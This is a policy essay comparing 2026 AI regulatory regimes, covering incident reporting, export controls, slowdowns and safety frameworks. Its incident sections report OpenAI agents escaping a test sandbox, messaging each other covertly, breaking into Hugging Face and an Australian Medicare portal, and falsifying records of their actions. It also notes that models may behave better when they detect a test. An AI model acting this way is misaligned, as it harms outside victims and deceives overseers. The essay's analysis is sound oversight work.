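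Aviation also has a useful way to encourage reporting of near misses. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. The FAA generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the person reports it promptly. AI developers could report near misses to a body like AISI on similar terms, but the protection should not cover a company that ignored a known danger.

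Other strengths of these industries will be much harder to copy. Aviation and medicine learned from frequent, limited failures. Investigators could study a crash and correct the rest of the fleet. *Drug safety* reports that around 2% of drugs in developed countries have been withdrawn because of safety problems since the 1960s, so regulators have had plenty of mistakes to study. Nuclear power is a closer match for catastrophic AI risk, because its regulators have to learn mostly from small faults.

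These industries also have tests that most experts accept. Engineers can bend a wing until it breaks, and doctors can compare patients who took a drug with patients who did not. No comparable test exists for whether people could lose control of an AI model. An AI model may also behave better when it detects a test, a problem engineers do not face when they test a wing.

Finally, aircraft change slowly enough for officials to keep up. The FAA typically takes five to eight years to certify an aircraft, according to the Special Committee. If a five-year review of an AI model finished in December 2026, it would have begun about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI regulators will have to make their decisions in weeks, with weaker evidence than the FAA had when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX.

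## How the regimes handled the AI incidents of 2026

Three events in 2026 offer more direct evidence about AI regimes than reactors and aircraft do. In April Anthropic withheld a model from the public because it was so good at hacking. In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal, and in July hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. These events show who found out first and who could act, but the known damage was too limited to show how any regime would cope with a catastrophe.

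These three incidents are a skewed sample. All involve American companies, and the public knows most of the details because the companies published them. A developer that hid a similar incident would not appear here.

### Who got Mythos

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing. It restricted access to give the software industry time to prepare, according to Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) names four partners, all large American companies: Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco.

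No law required Anthropic to hold the model back or specified whom to share it with. Its choice of partners was sensible up to a point, because customers everywhere benefit when Apple or Microsoft fixes a flaw, but a foreign hospital running its own software got no such help.

Governments had no right to demand access to the model either. Britain's AISI tested Mythos that month, but only because Anthropic agreed. CAISI's agreement with Anthropic offered the American government a similar route to access. The EU's AI Office could only engage informally with developers until 2 August, as Lawfare notes, so it could not have required Anthropic to provide the model. China could have kept Mythos off its market, but it had no way to demand a copy.

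Epoch AI's June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, partly supports Anthropic's caution. It found a jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but left unclear how much the model helped in finding them. On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with added safeguards. The partners therefore had a nine-week head start, about twice the maximum early access that the June executive order offers the government.

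A stricter regime would probably have produced much the same result, since a regulator would have had little reason to overrule a developer that was already being careful. Stricter rules would have mattered if a less cautious company had built Mythos first.

### Six weeks of warnings at OpenAI

The July break-in began with a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to find out how much the models could do, and tried to cut them off from the internet and from each other. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages anyway, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

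Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had also sometimes rewarded agents during training for getting answers by breaking out of the task. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part.

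The dates below come from OpenAI's account and from The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reach the internet during training | One internal OpenAI team |
| 27 June | An alert reveals agents moving around OpenAI's network, but the evaluation continues | OpenAI's on-call staff |
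| 5 July | Security staff respond to an outage the agents caused, and tests later resume | OpenAI's security team, without the full picture |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects and contains the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates an alert and connects it to Hugging Face | OpenAI |
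| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | Everyone |

OpenAI thus had about six weeks' notice that its agents could get out. The warnings failed because nobody connected them. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating, although another team had seen signs of it in May.

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI, which was running the test. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had received an alert. The dates OpenAI gave fit that account.

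Hugging Face had investigated the attack with open-source models. Only after the break-in did OpenAI bring the company into its trusted access programme, which gives defenders stronger cyber tools (OpenAI's first disclosure, 2026). Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded that all defenders need powerful models without restrictions, "not just a few selected ones" (Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?*). This is a fair criticism of programmes like Glasswing, because their organisers have to guess in advance who will be attacked, but it is a weaker argument for unrestricted release, which would give attackers the same tools.

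### What OpenAI had to report

OpenAI probably had no duty to report the break-in to any American state. Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under S.B. 53, Mission Local reported. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), New York and Illinois define a reportable incident in the same words as California. The paper argues that the hardest condition to meet was that the incident had to demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. Officials would often need a report to judge whether an incident meets that condition, so it makes little sense to require a report only when it does.

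OpenAI may have voluntarily sent California a report, which the state would keep out of public records. A duty to report would not have sped up the July disclosure, because S.B. 53 allows 15 days and OpenAI published within two days of the alert that started its investigation.

The European position is less clear. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident, and Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required it to, but might not require reports of future incidents. The Act's duties apply to models that a developer has put on the market, and OpenAI had not done this with the model that did most of the damage. The duty to report may therefore have depended on the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on the market but did less of the damage.

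The Act's exemption for research and testing does not cover testing in the real world (MLex, 2026). An experiment that escapes into another company's servers closely resembles a real-world test, even if nobody planned it. The Commission would be wise to treat it as one, because otherwise a developer would have fewer obligations to the public when its containment failed than when it tested openly.

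It is unclear whether OpenAI's message to the AI Office about Hugging Face was a formal incident report under the code. The Commission has confirmed a formal report on a different case, in which OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki and posted about 18,000 messages there over two months. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that outside researchers discovered the incident and that the Commission would not say when the report arrived. On another incident, known as "RubyGems", a Commission spokesperson said OpenAI was in contact with the AI Office but had filed no formal report (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026)). OpenAI had signed the EU's code, so even a signatory does not treat every such incident as formally reportable.

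### Investigators by invitation

The best independent account of the July attack was possible because OpenAI invited in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at the company. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had hired the security company CrowdStrike to help with its own investigation.

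OpenAI chose the period the METR team could study, which ended on 13 July. The team's remit excluded the earlier incidents during training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the quality of the company's response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR said the report disclosed every removal that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits for its experiments. It also acknowledged that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its decisions about the text.

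These limits don't make the findings wrong, and several of the findings are embarrassing for OpenAI. But the findings don't address why the company did not act on the May and June warnings. A regulator would care about that question most, and the public has only OpenAI's answer to it.

METR found that the agents tried to falsify the records of what they had done, and that they succeeded in parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated, though only on a small scale. An auditor who relied only on a developer's records could therefore miss some of what happened.

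METR has since set out what a proper investigation would need, including the ability to run the models involved, read complete records and interview staff, according to The Decoder. Of the existing regimes, only the EU's comes close to granting these powers, through its inspection rules. California says its subpoena produced little, and AISI and CAISI can't compel access.

### Australia finds out by email

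An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government system three weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried to get non-public data from a national health institute and failed. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

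OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after the Hugging Face attack led it to search old tests and training runs. It told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September by emailing an address the agency keeps for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours after OpenAI sent it, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach after nine days.

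The government's leaders heard about the breach three months after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the breach and at least 29 more to send the email, and the news then took nine days to reach the leaders within the government. On 24 July, during this period, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face attack. The agency apparently did not know that an OpenAI agent had already broken into an Australian government system.

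Australia had no dedicated AI safety law that could have required OpenAI to speak up sooner. Even in ordinary data breaches, Services Australia could not compel the affected companies to share information, including when a breach exposed credentials the agency had issued, according to agency plans reported in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman about the delay. Three other government systems may also have been affected. The government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review and is preparing an AI safety law for 2027.

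### What governments did next

American states acted faster than Congress. Within about five weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, 15 states had told the company to preserve its documents and Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena. California followed with a subpoena and a lawsuit in the autumn. Members of Congress proposed requiring developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their models, according to Tech Policy Press. But *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, noted that what policymakers learned still depended on what OpenAI chose to disclose.

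OpenAI also asked California to strengthen S.B. 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The request may be sincere, but a stricter law would also bind competitors that had not yet had to admit a similar failure.

By luck, the European Commission gained its enforcement powers 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure, so it could soon replace informal questions with compulsory ones. Its later requests to OpenAI and Anthropic covered the Hugging Face attack and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

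In Britain, AISI commented publicly on the attack in July, and ministers began work on incident reporting in October. China was not directly involved. Its clearest step was a channel for communicating about incidents, which followed Xi's September visit to Washington and may not have been a response to the attack.

### Which rules would have changed the outcome

A check at release would not have prevented either break-in. OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the Hugging Face attack, and the agent in the Medicare case was internal too. China's filing system, the American early-access scheme and the EU's launch-day reports all apply after the stage at which these agents did their damage.

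A rule requiring developers to monitor internal tests would have had the best chance of stopping the July attack. OpenAI says that its current system for reading models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the system using what it had learned from the incident. But the company already had such monitors in July and did not run them on these tests. A developer may need to weaken a model's safeguards to measure how well it can hack, but it can still monitor the model during the test.

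No regime clearly required this monitoring. The EU came closest, with its duty to protect models and the machines that hold them. That duty already covered OpenAI's commercial models, but it did not prevent the attack, perhaps because the Commission could not yet enforce it. Whether the duty also covered the unreleased model is the dispute described above.

A broader duty to report near misses might also have helped. If S.B. 53 had covered agents that escaped onto the internet, its 15-day deadline would have required a report by about 10 June, a month before the attack. Someone at OpenAI would have had to explain in writing what the agents were doing, and that alone might have prompted the company to connect the warnings. The duty might still have failed, since the staff who saw the first signs may not have recognised them as reportable.

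Giving a government the power to stop the test would have made little difference, because no official knew about the danger. The agents did much of their work at Hugging Face within 13 hours, and most governments could not have acted that fast even if someone had told them. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A regulator could make that rule compulsory for every developer and check that they followed it.

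A deadline for telling victims would have shortened only the later delays in the Australian case. If OpenAI had been required to report the breach to the government within five days of recording it, Services Australia would have heard by 17 August, at least 24 days sooner. The deadline would not have prevented the breach or shortened the weeks OpenAI took to find it.

Countries without frontier developers will usually depend on foreign regulators for early warning. Arnold and Llerena point out that the EU's AI Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with other countries under agreements. They had the United States in mind, but Australia could seek the same arrangement. Australia could also give developers a 24-hour emergency contact without a new law.

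## Who can stop or slow a frontier project

No government knew enough about the Hugging Face test to stop it. Many people argue that when officials do know of a danger, a centralised state such as China could halt a project, or slow a whole industry, more easily than a democracy could. China's leaders can give an order without passing a statute, defending the order before independent judges or facing voters afterwards.

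For that order to produce a real slowdown, four things have to be true:

1. The state can give the order.
2. It can detect companies that evade it.
3. It wants to slow down.
4. It can convince rival states that it has slowed down, because otherwise they will keep racing and it will be tempted to rejoin them.

China can certainly give the order. The best evidence on the rest comes from other activities that its government has tried to stop.

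### The cryptocurrency mining ban

China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining is the closest precedent for banning large AI training runs, because both activities need big computing sites and a lot of electricity. Bitcoin miners compete to add transactions to the currency's public ledger and earn new coins when they win. By 2021 China had warehouses full of the specialised computers they use.

In May 2021 a committee of China's State Council called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining, and over the next few weeks several provinces ordered mines to close. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates each country's share of the Bitcoin network's computing power from location data supplied by mining pools, which are groups of miners who share their earnings. The figures up to April 2021 come from ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, and the later ones from the Centre's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

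| Date | China's share of Bitcoin computing power |
|---|---|
| April 2020 | Over 65% |
| March 2021 | 49.1% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | Close to zero |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |

The ban can explain only the fall from 46%, since The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded* (2021) points out that China's share was already shrinking. The figure of zero for July and August is probably too low. As the Cambridge researchers note, miners could hardly have found or built enough hidden sites in one month to go from nothing to 22%. More likely, many of them never stopped, and hid their location with foreign proxy servers until they felt safe.

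The surviving miners relied on small, scattered sites and electricity from outside the public grid. Judging by the Cambridge figures, hidden Chinese mining power rose by about 30% between September and January. China's share fell slightly over the same period because the whole network grew even faster.

Defenders of central control can still call the mining ban a success, because China's share of mining more than halved and the biggest sites closed. Big sites are also the ones that matter for AI. A miner can spread a thousand machines across dozens of sheds because each works independently, but a frontier training run needs many thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. Officials could probably find a site that large from its electricity use alone.

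Unlike a Bitcoin mine, which has one purpose, a data centre full of AI chips might be training a new model or answering questions from users of an existing one. An inspector would need access to the company's records or software to tell the difference.

The ban also moved a lot of mining abroad. The network's total computing power fell to its lowest point on 27 June 2021, but by 21 December it had more than tripled and was almost back to its level before the ban. The American share rose from 22% in June to 38% in January. Chinese AI developers already rent data centres in Southeast Asia, so they could move work there too, unless the order covered their work overseas.

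### Officials who protect local industry

Beijing had asked local authorities to ease cryptocurrency miners out in January 2018, more than three years before the crackdown. Many stayed because they brought investment and bought hydropower that local producers had trouble selling.

Xiao Yi, the Communist Party secretary of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, went much further. From 2017 to 2021 he gave a mining company subsidies and a reliable power supply. The company used about a tenth of the city's electricity, and Xiao had subordinates falsify statistics to hide what it was doing. In 2023 a court sentenced him to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power.

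A sentence like that must frighten other officials, but Xiao hid one of the biggest electricity users in a city for about four years, in an industry that Beijing already disliked. A local official who had attracted a leading AI laboratory would have at least as much reason to protect it, and the central government would depend on that official's staff to report a violation.

### Video games and gene-edited babies

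China has twice stopped its whole video game industry from launching new games. Regulators approved none from March to December 2018 or from July 2021 to April 2022. Small studios waiting for a licence ran out of money, and even Tencent, one of the world's largest games companies, could do little but wait. The Cyberspace Administration could block new chatbots in the same way by refusing to accept filings.

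The freezes stopped only launches, though. Studios kept developing games for later release or for sale abroad, and people in China kept playing games that were already approved. A freeze on chatbot filings would likewise leave developers free to train stronger models and use them internally.

A small project can escape notice. In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. Chinese guidelines had ruled out such pregnancies since 2003, but the authorities investigated only after journalists reported the experiment. A court sent He to prison for three years, and legislators later made the practice a specific crime. The state punished He quickly, but only after the babies had been born. A frontier training run is much harder to hide than a few embryos, but an experiment that removes the safeguards from a downloaded model could go unnoticed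 in the same way.

These cases can't show whether China would want to slow AI. Its leaders saw cryptocurrency mining as a waste of power and a threat to financial control, and they worried about children's gaming habits. But they want China to lead in AI, and they dismissed a proposal from Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow down. If they changed their minds, they could probably close the largest training sites within weeks, but a centralised system doesn't make them more likely to do so.

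### How Washington took two models offline

The American government acted against Anthropic faster than China imposed any of these bans. The company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. The Commerce Department's order to cut off foreign nationals arrived at 5.21 p.m. on Friday, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers within hours. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) calls the order the first export control to target specific AI models. It came ten days after President Trump signed an order making federal vetting voluntary, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

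The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that such a letter takes effect at once, whereas an agency making an ordinary rule must first publish a draft and consider comments. The department had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

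Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter's stated legal basis. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in listed countries, including China and Russia, although the order covered foreigners of every nationality. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

The hardest legal question is whether anyone exported anything. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. But Fable's customers received only its answers, not its weights or code, and the department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on Fable's answers, a technique called distillation. The Harvard essay disputes this argument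 because engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules don't treat sharing the program as releasing the code. Rozenshtein adds that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law covered it.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. An official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that a trusted partner had found a serious way around Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had turned up only a few minor, known software flaws, which other companies' models could also find. American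 and British officials had helped test the safeguards before the launch.

Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but objected to the lack of a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence. It also argued that no developer can make safeguards that are impossible to bypass, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop almost every new release. That argument is good if the flaw was as minor as Anthropic said, but the government did not publish its evidence.

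Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. The word could mean better protection against hackers or something much broader.

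The order restricted only the use of two finished models. Anthropic could keep training their successors, and a danger from automated AI research would arise during that training. Rozenshtein notes that because the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, it may have shut out some of the people best able to repair the safeguards.

### The worry about arbitrary power

Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply chain risk earlier in the year. Rozenshtein writes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order, and that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability. An unexplained order against one company in the middle of a dispute gives reason to suspect that officials were retaliating, but none of this proves it.

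Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* argues that the department could have ended such speculation by stating publicly what threat it was addressing and what steps would remove it. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, objects that officials reviewed Fable before its release, then disabled it within a day of a company's complaint.

Arbitrary power is a problem for safety as well as fairness. A company that cannot tell what triggers an order doesn't know which precaution would prevent one. It also has less reason to show officials its next model early if doing so won't protect it later. Defenders of the order can fairly say that an emergency may leave no time to publish a rule. Congress could allow for this by authorizing an immediate order that expires after, say, two weeks unless officials justify it to a judge. The government could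 then have acted as quickly as it did with the June letter, but it would have had to produce its evidence before the controls ended.

### The pause in cryptography research

The American government has since intervened in research as well as finished products. During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, while testing unreleased models, each discovered mathematical flaws in some widely used encryption and told the government. The NSA then asked developers to stop looking for such flaws. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused their AI-powered cryptography research, according to two unnamed people cited in a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's since November.

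This is the closest known case of a government slowing a line of research at several frontier developers at once, and it did so by request. A centralised state would not obviously have done better. But the conditions were unusually favourable. Only a few companies were involved, they had reported the danger themselves, and the harm from criminals reading encrypted bank traffic was obvious. Companies may be less willing to give up work that brings in most of their revenue.

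Outsiders cannot confirm how complete the pause is. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, says it is unclear whether every company complied. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also repeated the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

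The NSA is considering firmer rules that might require companies to get government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and to show the agency any important result first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be legal requirements or who would enforce them. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research instead. The US government also tried to restrict encryption software in the 1990s and largely failed.

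Soghoian is probably right about a permanent ban, but a short pause is easier to justify. The newer encryption standards do not have the same weaknesses, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to adopt them in their own systems in the first half of 2027. If banks and governments also move quickly, fewer systems will be exposed with each month that passes without a published attack. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who rarely favours restrictions, said the government was right to make the decision in this case.

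VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. If his report is correct, the United States government already controls the release of some models. The public cannot judge whether officials are blocking the right ones, and developers outside the arrangement cannot learn from the decisions.

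### Can developers agree to slow down?

Developers might slow down together without being ordered to. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to cooperate on a slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Six days later four subscribers sued the companies (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers say that rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly are cheating customers, and they want to represent paying users across the country.

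The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own, and they do not object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). OpenAI has slowed down on its own. Fortune reported in late September that the company was pausing training for a second time after its agents had escaped a sandbox.

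Publicly agreeing with an essay may not amount to an illegal deal, so the plaintiffs could easily lose. But a firm agreement to slow down would be risky. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding that engineers had defended on safety grounds. The Court refused to consider the argument that competition itself was dangerous, an argument very close to the one for a slowdown.

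Yet in July senior employees of several leading laboratories signed a statement describing intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Amodei therefore asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to allow them through a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman said safety work need not wait for a waiver. Both may be right, because companies can share test methods under existing law, but a joint limit on training would be much harder to defend legally.

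In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, since companies allowed to discuss slowing down could also discuss prices. Congress could avoid the problem by setting the limit itself, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. China has an advantage here because its government could call the leading developers together and give them all the same limit, and no customer could sue them for complying.

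### One product or a whole industry

Any government with authority over a company can stop a product if the company controls access to it. The EU's AI Office can order a model withdrawn from the European market, but it cannot stop a developer from training one in California. Britain has no specific power to halt a model, and the clause ministers have proposed deals mainly with inspections and sanctions.

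Slowing an industry means limiting every developer for months, including in work that no customer sees. The Chinese leadership could order this more easily than an American president, who would probably need Congress for anything lasting. Most of the blocking powers in the current American bills apply to individual models. The June directive shows that a democracy can act quickly, but it is weak evidence that the United States could enforce a long slowdown.

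Competition between states makes both harder, in different ways. When a government stops one product, the main cost is lost business. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, by the former export-control official William Reinsch, warns that strict controls push foreign buyers towards other suppliers and encourage other countries to develop alternatives, as happened with satellites and night-vision equipment. With AI, each use of this power could also leave the government with fewer foreign customers it can cut off. A foreign company that lost Fable overnight has good reason to switch to a Chinese model it can download, which no government could then turn off.

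An industry-wide slowdown puts the United States' technical lead at risk. Suppose American developers are seven months ahead and pause for six. If Chinese developers continue at full speed, the lead shrinks to one month. If they progress only half as fast without new American models to learn from, it shrinks to four. Nobody can say with much confidence which is closer to the truth. The cryptography pause has already raised fears of losing the lead. One of Reuters' sources said it had set Anthropic back nearly two months, at a time when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind.

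Ordinary safety rules are much less burdensome than a long halt to training. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls will not keep frontier AI from spreading, but that Washington could regulate developers at home more effectively without harming competition. Unlike a short review before release, a long halt would probably require China to stop training too.

China might find it harder than the United States to convince a rival that it had stopped a frontier project. For two months in 2021, the best public data showed almost no Bitcoin mining in China, while many miners apparently carried on. They were hiding from their own government, but the same data would have misled a foreign government. Beijing would have a fair chance of hearing about an American violation, because American companies have employees who talk to reporters and customers who sue. But leaks and lawsuits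 are unreliable too, since the NSA's dealings with developers over encryption stayed secret for months. Each country would need inspectors, or monitoring equipment it trusted, in the other's data centres. In September the two governments announced a dialogue that includes a channel for reporting incidents, but they have not announced any inspections.

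## Are the regimes converging on self-assessment checked by state testing?

Countries that cannot yet verify each other's promises to stop training may still be adopting similar rules for ordinary development. One popular view is that they are settling on a single arrangement in which the developer writes a safety plan and tests its own model, and a government body checks the results. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) says that under California's law, companies design the precautions and disclose their evidence, because they have much of the expertise, and government bodies verify that evidence. This approach tries to avoid both writing rules too early, which can entrench mistakes, and waiting for certainty, which leaves the public exposed.

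### What nine frameworks have in common

The best evidence of convergence is a CSIS comparison of nine frameworks as they stood in June 2026: six American state laws and bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code, the Seoul commitments that developers made in 2024, and a proposal Anthropic wrote for legislators. All nine ask the developer to write a safety framework, publish it (often in redacted form), and assess and reduce its model's risks.

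All four of those tasks belong to the developer. State testing is not among them, and the nine frameworks differ even on private audits. The Illinois law, a Michigan bill and, with some exceptions, the EU's code require outside checks, while California, New York and a Massachusetts bill leave them optional. The comparison therefore supports the claim of convergence on self-assessment much better than the claim of convergence on state testing.

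The frameworks also differ in which companies and risks they cover. Michigan's bill sets its thresholds in dollars instead of FLOP. It applies to a model that cost over $5 million in computing power if its developer spent over $100 million on models in the past year, apparently to cover cheap but strong models like DeepSeek-R1. All the American texts cover weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, and most add loss of control. The European code adds large-scale manipulation.

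The count of nine also overstates the convergence. Six of the texts come from American states whose legislators borrowed from each other, and one of those six reached the governor but did not become law. None of the nine is a law or bill from an Asian country.

### A small circle of authors

The frameworks resemble each other largely because they share origins. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with a draft that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish such frameworks and to withhold any model whose risks they judged unacceptable. Twenty companies have signed the commitments, according to CSIS. Legislators in California and the drafters of the European code later turned similar promises into duties.

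CSIS finds that the same people worked on AI rules on both sides of the Atlantic, and it doubts that Europe exported its rules to the United States. Yoshua Bengio supported California's S.B. 1047 and then helped lead the drafting of the EU's code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University was a vice-chair of one of the code's working groups and co-wrote California's report on frontier policy. The same few companies commented on nearly everything. Laws now influence company documents too. Zhu (2026) found in *Silent Revision* that an Anthropic compliance document repeats California's wording on updates almost verbatim.

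This makes the agreement weaker evidence than it looks. If nine legislatures had reached the same answer separately, it would probably have some merit, but these nine texts came from one circle of experts and companies and mainly show what the companies can accept. CSIS itself calls the shared measures a "minimum common denominator". *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticizes the Seoul commitments more sharply, arguing that developers define safety, decide whether they have achieved it and interpret the results.

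### Do China, South Korea and Japan fit?

The table separates the two halves of the convergence claim and adds what officials can do about a bad result.

| Regime | Must developers assess their models? | Does the state test them? | What can officials do about a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes, mainly for content | Yes, mainly for content | Refuse the filing |
| US, federal | No | By agreement | Disputed export powers |
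| US, states | Yes | Not yet | Sue |
| European Union | Yes | It can, but no known case | Order changes or withdrawal |
| United Kingdom | No | By agreement | No specific power |
| South Korea | Yes, for the largest models | Ministry and institute can check | Suspend the service |
| Japan | No | By agreement | Advise; orders proposed |

China fits the description best on paper, since companies assess their chatbots and officials then test them. But these checks mostly cover content, and none of the twelve developers in Zhu's study is Chinese. Chinese experts are closer to the Western approach than Chinese regulators are. The World Internet Conference study, which Chinese researchers largely wrote, calls for countries to coordinate their safety evaluations so they can compare results. Its contributors included staff of SaferAI, a non-profit that grades Western developers' frameworks.

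South Korea's law imposes similar duties, but its threshold is far above the size of Korean models. Better evidence of convergence there is the safety framework that Naver, a Korean internet company, voluntarily published in 2024 and has since revised. Japan has a testing institute and guidelines but no duty to assess a model, though the planned amendment would bring it closer to the others.

American states require companies to assess their own AI systems but don't test those systems themselves, while Britain and the US federal government test systems without requiring self-assessment. New York is beginning to fill its gap in testing with a state-backed centre at Binghamton University that will test AI systems independently, according to Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026). The regimes are becoming more alike, but so far only China's content rules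 routinely combine compulsory self-assessment with state tests.

### The institutes' joint tests

The testing institutes are converging faster than the laws. In 2024 several of them formed a network now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. Britain coordinates the network, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

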